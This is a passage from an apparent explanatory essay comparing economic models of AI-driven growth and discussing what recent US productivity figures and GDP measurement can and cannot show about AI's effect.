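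| Korinek and colleagues | 2.4% to 15.4% in 2030 | No, the scenario sets AI progress |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite within six years of automating algorithm research | Yes |

The only model in the table with a research equation for algorithms also gives the fastest growth. The separate algorithm sector is only part of the reason, because that model also lets AI labour make up for any shortage of people. If weak links limited output as much as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, the same algorithm sector would raise output far less.

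### What current productivity figures can show

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks earlier investments in AI are starting to raise productivity, but says several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm a trend.

However, the 2025 figure doesn't show why output per hour rose. It also rises when firms buy more equipment or when less productive businesses close. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against reading too much into recent data, partly because in February 2026 the government's budget forecasters began counting on productivity gains from AI.

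Faster research is an especially unlikely explanation for growth in 2025. In the example with β at 3.1, AI would have had to double the productivity of all other research overnight to add 1.3 percentage points to growth. If AI did contribute, it probably did so by helping people with their existing work.

The official figures may also measure AI badly. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge spending on data centres, and understate the wider benefits. For example, companies often record the cost of training a model as an ordinary expense instead of an investment. Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality. If people spent 0.3% of GDP on AI services, and the same money bought three times as much each year, missing that improvement entirely would understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

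Even perfect GDP figures could not yet distinguish the main forecasts. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Jones and Tonetti's historical case would be even harder to detect, because growth rises by only half a percentage point in about 50 years.
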